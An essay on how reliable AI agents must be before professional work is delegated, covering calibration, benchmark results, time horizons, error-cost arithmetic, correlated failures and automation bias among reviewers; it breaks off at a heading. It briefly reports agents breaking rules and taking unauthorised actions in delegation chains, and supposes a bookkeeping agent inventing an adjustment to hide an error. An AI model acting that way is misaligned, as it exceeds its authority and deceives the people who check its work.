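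Suppose a table has 500 rows, 450 right and 50 wrong. One model reports 90% confidence for every row. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help a lawyer find the errors. Another model reports 99% for the 450 right rows and 97% for the 50 wrong ones. It is badly overconfident about the wrong rows, but its discrimination is perfect, because a lawyer who checked every row below 98% would find all 50 errors.

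To measure calibration, Rabanser and colleagues group tasks by stated confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its success rate, and subtract the average gap from 1. To measure discrimination, they pair every success with every failure and calculate how often the success had the higher confidence. A discrimination score of 1 is perfect, and assigning confidence at random would give about 0.5.

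They also use the Brier score, which penalises the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. It reflects both properties but can hide a big difference between them. The average penalty is 0.090 for the model that always reports 90%, and about 0.094 for the model whose confidence identifies every error. The overall Princeton score measures predictability only by the Brier score, so it would rate the two models almost the same. A firm that plans to have lawyers check only the doubtful rows should ask for the discrimination result.

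It should also test its threshold on past work first, because a rule such as "check everything below 98%" depends on knowing how this model uses the scale.

### What the Princeton tests found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds.

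Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also:

- gave it five rewordings of each instruction;
- made its tools fail with a probability of 20%, for example by returning an error;
- changed the names and formats of the data its tools returned;
- asked it to rate its own confidence after finishing;
- had an AI judge look for broken rules and rate the harm.

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on the airline tasks and barely visible on GAIA.

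Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways, which adds variation between runs. Agents tended to choose similar types of action each time but perform them in a different order.

Most models handled tool failures and changes in format well. Surprisingly, rewording the instructions caused more trouble for many of them. However, the faults in the test were fairly simple and may not represent what happens when a firm replaces its document system.

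Calibration improved noticeably, especially in the Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. A recent model may therefore estimate its overall error rate fairly well without being much better than older models at identifying which of its answers are wrong.

Recent models also broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common violation on the airline tasks was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which is a concern for anyone planning to delegate payments.

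These results have limits. Other researchers found errors in 24 of the airline test's original 50 tasks. Removing those tasks made the agents look better calibrated, since an agent that is confident in a correct answer appears overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Each benchmark used only one harness, and neither consists of legal, medical or financial deliverables. Where possible, the researchers also set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero, so customers who use a higher setting may see more variation.

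### Would a better model solve the problem?

One objection to the framework is that a sufficiently capable model would also be reliable. A model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports 100% confidence. If models are heading toward that point, measuring reliability separately seems unnecessary.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tests. Two imperfect models can have the same accuracy and fail in very different ways. The researchers also expect testers to keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve.

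Higher accuracy limits how inconsistent outcomes can be, but consistency still matters when accuracy is high. At 60% accuracy, outcome consistency can be anywhere from 0.04 to 1. The lowest possible value rises to 0.64 at 90% accuracy and about 0.96 at 99%. Even at 99%, a firm should expect about five errors in 500 contracts, and it matters a great deal to the lawyer who has to find them whether they all come from scanned documents or occur at random.

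There is little evidence on newer models. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave 13 agents three attempts at each multi-stage analytical task, and counted a task as consistently solved only if every decision was correct on all three. If GPT-6 Astra passed a task labelled "stop" once, it passed that task on all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5 was also more consistent on "stop" tasks than on tasks labelled "go", while GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, was more consistent on "go" tasks.

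On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents never got any task right three times in a row. The best agent, GPT-5.6 Luna, did so on 11.1% of these tasks. The failures recurred from one attempt to the next, so running the agents again wouldn't have helped much. This suggests that newer models still have consistent weaknesses, but it doesn't show whether overall reliability has improved since Opus 4.7.

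### The price of a higher success rate

METR's time horizons, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), show how much task length a customer gives up by asking for a higher success rate. METR times human experts on more than a hundred tasks, runs an agent six times on each, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time the task takes a human. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths, in human time, at which the curve predicts those success rates.

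For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. The 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a summary by the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026, at 16 hours or more. The commentator Ramez Naam reads METR's 80% figure for the same model as 4 hours (Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of at least four for both models.

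Even 80% is a low bar for a high-stakes task. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. The fitted curve gives a rough idea, though. If Mythos Preview's horizons were exactly 16 hours and 4 hours, the curve would follow a simple rule:

odds of success = 16 hours / length of task

The odds of success on a 4-hour task are 4 to 1, or 80%. They rise to 9 to 1 (90%) for a task of about 1 hour 47 minutes, and to 99 to 1 (99%) for a task of about ten minutes. If the 50% horizon is longer than 16 hours, the curve is flatter and the 99% horizon is even shorter.

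The ten-minute figure is an extrapolation and could easily be wrong by a large factor. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a human anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the AI. Human time is therefore a poor guide to difficulty around the ten-minute mark. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human timings could also move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although it would hardly change how fast they double.

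METR itself attaches several warnings to these numbers:

- Measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it was using.
- A horizon describes how long the work takes a human, not how long an agent can run unattended.
- The human experts were new to the projects, so someone who already knew the work could often do it faster.
- Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and automatic marking. Agents do worse on messier work.

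*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new set of tasks includes much longer and more open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful.

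Figures from inside AI companies are far lower than METR's. Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He argues that the famous charts are misleading, and his OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Employees also choose which tasks to hand over, so the figures don't come from a controlled test. Still, METR's figures are in hours and these are in minutes, a difference too large for a customer to ignore. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real work from Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

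### How many clean runs a rare failure needs

The number of test runs a customer needs before a model seems safe depends on how rare failures have to be.

If a model fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers look for the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 1%, so a firm has decent evidence that the model fails less than once in a hundred runs. To support a claim of less than one failure in 10,000 runs, the firm needs 30,000 runs without a failure. If a lawyer spends an hour checking each run, that is about 15 years of full-time work. One failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from about 1% to about 1.6%.

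To estimate how often the model misses a clause, the firm has to count only the contracts that contain one. Suppose it tests the model on a past deal with 500 contracts, of which 40 contain a change-of-control clause, and the model finds all 40. The firm then has 40 trials, not 500, of the error it fears most, a missed clause. The upper bound on the rate of missed clauses is about 7%, so the model could still miss one clause in fourteen. The other 460 contracts only test whether the model reports clauses that aren't there.

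The trials must also be independent and resemble the future work. Forty contracts drafted from the same template are closer to one trial than to forty. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence. It also argues that changing the model, the prompt or a tool can invalidate earlier evidence.

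News of failures can't replace this sort of test. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia wrote for the government that cited works that don't exist and included an invented court quotation, apparently because of AI errors. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from this case without knowing how many similar reports had no such errors.

Testing alone is impractical for ruling out the rarest failures. Rabanser and colleagues cite an American aviation target of no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule, showing that a system meets this target would take about three billion hours of testing without a catastrophic error. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power therefore also model in advance how a system could fail. This is harder with a language model because its internal workings are much less well understood than a reactor's.

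### How errors build up over long work

Small error rates add up when a job has many steps, as they did over the 57 criteria in Harvey's legal task. If the steps are independent and any error ruins the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a 100-step job only 37% of the time. To raise that to 90%, it would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time.

In real work, an agent can notice a mistake and correct it, which makes long jobs safer than this calculation suggests. But one mistake can also make later ones more likely. For example, an agent that keeps a company's books might record a customer's deposit as revenue in January. February's accounts start from January's closing balance, so they would be wrong too, even if the agent handled every February transaction correctly. If it then made up an adjustment to make the books match the bank balance,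 an accountant who looked at them in June would have trouble finding the original error.

METR's figures suggest that errors accumulating at a steady rate don't fully explain why agents fail longer tasks. If an agent had the same risk of a fatal error in each hour of human work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For GPT-5, that would be 44 minutes, but METR reported 25 minutes. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 always failed some tasks of a given length and always passed others, because some tasks were beyond its ability even when they were short.

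OpenAI's agents complete a smaller share of its research staff's tasks when the tasks are longer. By autumn 2026, they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Success varied even more by type of work than by length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of models, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents as the models improved, so the rise since March may not be entirely due to better models.

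Adding a second agent to check the first may help less than a customer expects. If each agent missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates greatly underestimates how often both fail. They also cite evidence that longer chains of delegation can lead to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents complete more of the work.

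The contract review is less exposed to these problems than its size suggests. METR would count it as 500 short tasks rather than one large one, because the agent can read each contract separately and an error in one needn't affect the next. At 99% accuracy per contract, the firm should expect about five wrong rows, though the chance of a table with no errors would be under 1%.

The exception is any decision that applies to every contract. If the agent writes its own definition of a change-of-control clause and leaves out restrictions that appear under "assignment", it can apply that definition correctly to all 500 contracts and still miss every such restriction. A lawyer could check the definition in five minutes before the agent opens the first contract.

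## How reliable must a model be before a task is worth delegating?

The reliability a task requires depends on the cost of doing the work by hand, the cost of checking the model's version, and the cost of the errors the check misses. Patwardhan and colleagues published average figures for the first two alongside GDPval. They are for GPT-5, now an old model, but the same calculation works for any model.

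### The saving before counting errors

The researchers imagine an expert who gives the model one try at a task, reviews the result, and does the whole task herself if it isn't good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − w) × human time

Here w stands for the chance that the expert accepts the model's work. The average task took a human 404 minutes, and review took 109. GPT-5 needed about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39%:

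4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert therefore works 1.12 times as fast as she would alone, saving 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours. OpenAI's announcement of GDPval described frontier models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) points out that this figure covers only the model's own time.

The table keeps GPT-5's speed and the same review time, and changes only w.

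| Share of work accepted (w) | Expected time | Speed compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 404 minutes | 1.0 times |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 minutes | 1.12 times |
| 60% | 275 minutes | 1.5 times |
| 80% | 194 minutes | 2.1 times |
| 95% | 134 minutes | 3.0 times |
| 100% | 113.5 minutes | 3.56 times |

If w is below 28%, the expert would work faster without the model. GPT-4o, with a w of 12.5%, would have slowed her down. Even a perfect model would make her at most about 3.6 times as fast, because she would still spend 109 minutes reviewing its work. To save more time than that, she would have to review faster or skip the review.

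Before putting a newer model's score into the formula, a customer should check what the score measures. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. But CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality* gives 38.8% as the share of tasks GPT-5 won or drew, so the 39% probably includes ties. A customer can't calculate w from GDPval-AA ratings, because they compare models only with each other.

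GPT-5's w also excludes deliverables that lost the comparison but were good enough to use. Only about 29% of the severity ratings for its losses were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the rater preferred the model's version after all. If the expert accepted everything fit for use, w would be about 82% and she would work 2.2 times as fast. The 1.12 figure therefore understates the speedup for a customer who only needs adequate work.

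The review time is uncertain too. It is the average time graders took when they first saw a task, and a partner who has to sign the result might need longer.

### Adding the cost of missed errors

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. That cost is easy to add:

expected loss per task = p × (1 − c) × L

In this term, p is the chance that the model's work contains a serious error, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and L is the loss if the reviewer misses it. 61% of GPT-5's deliverables lost, and raters judged about 3% of those catastrophic, so p is about 0.61 × 0.03 = 1.8%. GDPval didn't measure c, so suppose it is 80%.

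In money, the average task cost $361 for a human to do and $86 to review, and a GPT-5 run cost about 76 cents:

0.76 + 86 + 0.61 × 361 ≈ $307

Delegation therefore saves $54 per task. It stops paying when the expected loss is larger than that:

0.018 × 0.2 × L = 54, which gives L ≈ $15,000

The $12 million mistake in the factory memo is 800 times as large. The $15,000 limit depends on several assumptions:

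- Only losing deliverables contain catastrophic errors. The factory memo won its comparison, so the true p could be higher.
- The severity ratings, which cover a sample of one old model's work, apply to the customer's tasks. They also count failures such as insulting a customer, which may cost very little.
- Every rejected deliverable means a complete redo.
- Labour costs the median American wage for the occupation. If the expert's time cost three times as much, the limit would be about $45,000.
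- The reviewer catches four serious errors in five.
- The expert working alone never makes a serious error.

The limit depends heavily on the catch rate, falling to $7,500 at 60% and rising to $60,000 at 95%. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of errors in American food-aid payments, handles such uncertainty well. It assumes that AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that staff correct 80% of the real errors it flags, then recalculates the results with each rate at 60% and 100%. It also treats finding an error and fixing it as separate steps. If a reviewer of GPT-5's work found 80% of serious errors but properly fixed only 80% of those, 36% would get through and the limit would be about $8,300.

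A customer who knows L can solve for the highest acceptable error rate. The next table assumes the same $54 saving and 80% catch rate. Its last column uses the 3/n rule to estimate how many error-free test runs would support that rate.

| Loss from one missed error | Highest acceptable p | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.7% | about 110 |
| $100,000 | 0.27% | about 1,100 |
| $1 million | 0.027% | about 11,000 |

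When the potential losses are largest, a model could be reliable enough without anyone being able to show it. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) ran into this problem when testing rules for deciding which AI answers to a set of hard questions could be released without expert review. The strictest rule had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but with a 5% tolerance, the paper's method didn't approve any rule in 30 repetitions, even with 800 expert evaluations. It sent the questions to human experts instead.

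### How much review to buy

To catch more errors, a firm must pay for more checking time. Lijo uses a model from search theory in which each extra minute of checking has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. If the 109 minutes of checking in GDPval catch 80% of serious errors, a second 109 minutes would catch 80% of the remainder, bringing the total to 96%. But the second check would cost another $86, more than the $54 that delegating to GPT-5 saved.

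A model with a w of 80% would save about $202 per task, or $116 after paying for both reviews. Even if its p were still 1.8%, the largest loss worth risking would rise to about $160,000. Better average work can therefore make a task safer to delegate if the firm spends some of the saving on checking.

Lijo also works out when checking stops being worthwhile. Suppose it takes an average of five minutes to find an error, ten minutes to fix it, and 600 minutes to undo the damage if it is missed. Checking then saves time only if more than 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. Above that error rate, a worker who checks for the ideal amount of time still lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts. A better model therefore shortens the checking but doesn't reduce errors in the finished work until its own error rate falls below 0.85%.

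A worker loses more by underestimating the error rate than by overestimating it. With the same figures, and an AI model that errs in more than 8.5% of drafts, a worker who thinks the error rate is a tenth of its true value loses 33.5 minutes per draft once the damage is counted. One who thinks it is ten times the true value loses only seven minutes, on unnecessary checks. These results come from a mathematical model with simple assumptions, but they give a firm good reason to round its estimate of p upwards.

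For an agent that takes many small actions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reviewing every action if the expected harm from an unreviewed one exceeds the cost of reviewing it. When the harm is smaller, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed depends on how far errors spread into later actions. In the book's example, that share is 78% when the harm is a third of the review cost, but only 8% when the harm is four fifths of it.

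### The professional's own errors

The $15,000 limit compares the model with a human who never makes a serious mistake. The fair comparison is with the professional who would otherwise do the work. Call her rate of serious errors h, and suppose that her errors cost as much as the model's and nobody checks her work. She still redoes 61% of the tasks after GPT-5's attempt, so delegation removes her errors only from the other 39%:

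extra serious errors per task = p × (1 − c) − w × h

If she makes a serious error in 0.5% of tasks, the limit rises from $15,000 to about $33,000. If her error rate is above about 0.9%, delegation leads to fewer serious errors than she would make alone, so a larger L strengthens the case for it.

Human error rates are harder to find than model scores, but *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) measured one. Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a doctor or a language model had written them. The doctors' summaries averaged 1.82 errors and the model's 2.91. The reviewers judged that, in total, five of the doctors' errors and six of the model's could have caused permanent harm.

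A physician reviewing the model's drafts would have to remove about 37% of the errors to match the doctors' total. Of the most dangerous errors, the model made six and the doctors made five, so the reviewer would have to catch only one in six. Neither catch rate is demanding. But the counts of dangerous errors are too small to show whether the model or the doctors make more of them, and the analysis dates from July 2024. The model's summaries as a whole also scored higher for potential harm than the doctors' did, at 0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7.

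Average quality scores can hide this sort of difference. Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, had clinicians compare 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital, again without knowing the author. The total quality scores didn't differ, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries for routine use and only 85.3% of GPT-4o's.

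The human error rate also depends on what counts as an error and which humans do the work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects American auditors, looks for audits without enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) reports that the board found such deficiencies in 26% of the Big Four audits it inspected in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025, but casts doubt on the last figure. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports 2025 rates of 34% and 33% for two smaller firms.

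However, a deficient audit hasn't necessarily reached the wrong conclusion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, a guide from an industry body, reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to restate its accounts. Inspectors also pick riskier audits, so these rates don't describe audits in general. A seller could claim that a model beats the human error rate by using the 34% deficiency rate for humans but counting only restatements for the model.

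Sometimes the comparison favours the human. Lijo reworks an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants did a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but added 24.5 wrong answers per hundred, so using GPT-4 saved time overall only if correcting a wrong answer took less than 11.5/0.245, or about 47 minutes. Correcting an error that quickly is implausible for most client work.

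### Losses that don't average out

A one in a thousand chance of losing $10 million has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $10,000. Treating the two as equal is reasonable for a business that can absorb the $10 million and will do the task many thousands of times. A small practice might have to close after one such loss, even if it had saved money on earlier tasks. Similarly, a hospital's good average doesn't help a patient with a permanent injury. Rabanser and colleagues therefore treat their safety measures as hard constraints, so better performance elsewhere can't offset any deterioration in them.

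An expected-cost calculation also leaves out how gains and losses are divided. In the GDPval case, the firm keeps the $54 and the client bears most of the loss. If the firm covers only a tenth of the loss, delegation looks profitable to the firm until L reaches $150,000, but the firm and client together are worse off once L exceeds $15,000.

The same conflict can arise inside a firm. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to delegate a task and how carefully to check the result, while the employer bears a larger loss from failure. Even a perfectly rational worker can gain from delegating when the employer loses. A slight difference in how well two workers spot errors can lead one to do the task by hand and the other to delegate it. In some cases a better AI makes the employer worse off, because the worker responds by checking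 less. These results are theoretical, but they suggest that a firm should set the reliability threshold itself rather than leave it to workers, and should count the client's losses as well as its own.

### When one fault reaches many clients

Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance of a serious error, which would cost $100,000. The expected total loss is $1 million, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, about ten clients suffer one and the actual loss is close to that figure. More than twenty errors would be very unusual. If all the errors come from a single fault in a shared model, there is a 99% chance that nothing happens and a 1% chance that all 1,000 clients are affected, at a cost of $100 million.

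Using different models for different clients doesn't fully solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they were from different companies. A second model, even one from another company, is therefore a weaker check than its accuracy suggests.

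Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree more often than chance. The models are also old. Still, the link with accuracy is worrying because it suggests that models could become more alike as they improve.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. Some of this increase is legitimate, because good judges would turn down the same weak applicants. But if one model underrates an applicant, the next employer's model is more likely to do so too, so applying to many employers helps less than their number suggests.

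Insurers worry about the same pattern on a larger scale. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks the industry could handle one $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, proposes that the federal government prepare to cover catastrophic, correlated AI losses that private insurers can't. Insurers have an interest in stressing risks they would rather not cover, but the arithmetic supports their concern.

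### As good as a person, or better?

Some would say a model is good enough once the model and its reviewer together do at least as well as the professional alone. On this view, if a model's reviewed drafts contain fewer dangerous errors than summaries doctors write themselves, a hospital exposes its patients to more harm by waiting for something better. People, like AI models, can also make the same mistakes as one another. Junior lawyers who learned from the same partner may all overlook assignment clauses, and a bad template can spread an error through a whole firm without any AI.

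Others want a stricter standard for the model because its errors are correlated. A doctor who misunderstands a drug endangers her own patients, and colleagues who understand it may notice. A model could repeat the same mistake in every hospital that uses it, and a second model might make it too. Even if the model's average error rate were slightly lower than the doctors', its errors could do far more harm in its worst year than theirs would in any year.

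The parity standard seems right for losses that are small, reversible and separate. The case for a stricter standard is stronger for other losses, but the extra strictness should depend on how far one fault could spread before somebody noticed. That case doesn't justify requiring a model to be, say, ten times better than a person at everything. In the contract review, the firm could set L for the agent's definition of a change-of-control clause at the combined loss from every clause that a bad definition would miss. It could then pay for much more careful review of the definition than of any single row.

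The firm can't do this for faults that also affect other firms' clients. It doesn't know how many other firms use the same model, and it wouldn't pay for their losses. Each firm could correctly conclude that delegation is worth the risk, yet together they could leave an insurer with more claims than it can pay.

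## Do human reviewers catch the model's errors?

The $15,000 limit calculated from GDPval assumes that a reviewer catches four out of five serious errors. GDPval didn't measure that figure, but most arguments for delegation depend on a similar one. A seller can admit that its model makes mistakes and still recommend it for contracts or prescriptions, because a professional will check the work first. The protection this gives depends on the catch rate, which is the share of the model's serious errors that a reviewer finds before they do harm.

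### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the contract table has a "no clause" entry for a supplier whose contract, on page 31, forbids the manufacturer to "transfer its interest, directly or indirectly". To catch the mistake, the lawyer checking the table must know enough law to see that a sale of shares might count as an indirect transfer. She needs the contract itself, with its schedules and amendments, because the model's summary won't contain the sentence the model overlooked. She needs time to read it, and the authority to send the table back even if the client expects it that evening. She also needs some reason to doubt the entry, or she is unlikely to read page 31 closely.

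A firm's rules can require that a reviewer have competence, access and authority. But the time she has for each table depends on how many arrive that week, and whether she expects errors depends largely on how often she has seen the model make one.

### Automation bias

Automation bias, or accepting a machine's output too readily, is much older than language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea from aviation research to medical decision-support software. A reviewer with this bias may act on a false alarm, or miss a real problem because the software didn't flag it. In the contract review, missed problems are the bigger worry.

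To measure automation bias, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, so they often plant the errors themselves. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) designed a randomised trial of this kind using ChatGPT-4o. Their preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, compares physicians who receive erroneous recommendations with those who receive error-free ones. All the physicians have been trained in AI and can choose whether to use the model's advice. These conditions are close to the human review that hospitals and law firms promise.

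*Augmentation or erosion?* takes its clearest experimental estimate of the size of the effect from Dratsch and colleagues, who had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting a rating for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the product's credibility, then made twelve of the next forty wrong.

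| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced group corrected fewer than half of the wrong suggestions. They were competent, could see the image, and were free to disagree, but they had no reason to doubt the suggestion.

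Correct suggestions may account for part of the gap in each row, so the table doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included a baseline without AI advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline.

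Evidence from ordinary practice is a little more encouraging. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms. Clinicians accepted a quarter of the software's wrong diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and presumably corrected the rest, but 10% of the misdiagnosed cases led to unnecessary drugs.

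These figures make the assumed catch rate of 80% look optimistic, though none of them comes from professionals reviewing a current frontier model, and there is much less to check in a mammogram rating than in a legal memo. If the catch rate were 75%, the GDPval limit would fall from $15,000 to $12,000. At the inexperienced radiologists' 19.8%, it would be about $3,700.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. This is a problem for "no clause" entries, which take longer to check than any others in the table. Non-specialists and junior trainees are more likely to agree with wrong output, and a firm would probably assign them to check 500 rows.

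### Rarer errors are harder to watch for

If a model gets one row in ten wrong, a lawyer checking the table soon finds a mistake and keeps looking for more. If it gets one row in a hundred wrong, she has about an even chance of checking the first 69 rows against the contracts without finding an error. In the mammogram study, ten correct suggestions were enough to establish credibility.

She also gets very little feedback. When she overlooks a wrong row, she doesn't find out that day, and the supplier may not raise the clause for months. Careless checking can therefore look the same to her as careful checking when there are no errors to find.

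A better model can therefore improve the finished work by less than its accuracy suggests. Suppose an old model errs in 5% of rows and an alert reviewer catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of the rows that reach the client are wrong. A new model errs in only 1% of rows, but the reviewer has relaxed and catches 30% of the errors, so 0.7% of the client's rows are still wrong. The model's error rate has fallen by 80%, but the error rate in the finished work has fallen by only 30%. These catch rates are made up, but a firm that upgrades its model should measure its reviewers' catch rate again.

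### Twice the code, fewer comments

Software companies have the best records of how professionals review AI work, because they log each review. A programmer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

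The company reached the target in the tenth month. Merged output per engineer rose 2.31 times. Human review didn't keep up:

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests written per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

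Total volume grew 3.1 times because the company also had more people writing code, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. If the shares in the table apply to the whole increase, about four times as many pull requests now go through without a human comment (about 245 for every 61 before).

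The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly, and follow-up fixes did not become noticeably more common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The code may have been good, the automated reviewers may have caught the bugs, or human comments may never have caught many serious ones. The records don't show which explanation is right, and they don't include defects that nobody has noticed yet. The study is also observational and covers one company with unlimited AI budgets.

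Reviewers at this company treated AI-written code at least as carefully as other code. Comparing changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, He and colleagues found that those with an AI label were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first review to merging. Overall scrutiny still fell because there was much more to review.

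Evidence from public repositories is mixed on whether people review AI-written code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined repositories from 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI had a formal review by someone other than the author, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for much of it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI closed with no explicit review.

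When people do review AI-written code, it can take more work than reviewing human-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code, although a study by He and colleagues found no such difference. Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said the growing volume of code to review can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews.

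A law firm that doubles the number of contracts it reviews without adding partners should expect something similar. Its policy might still require a lawyer to check every table, and its records might show an approval for each one.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

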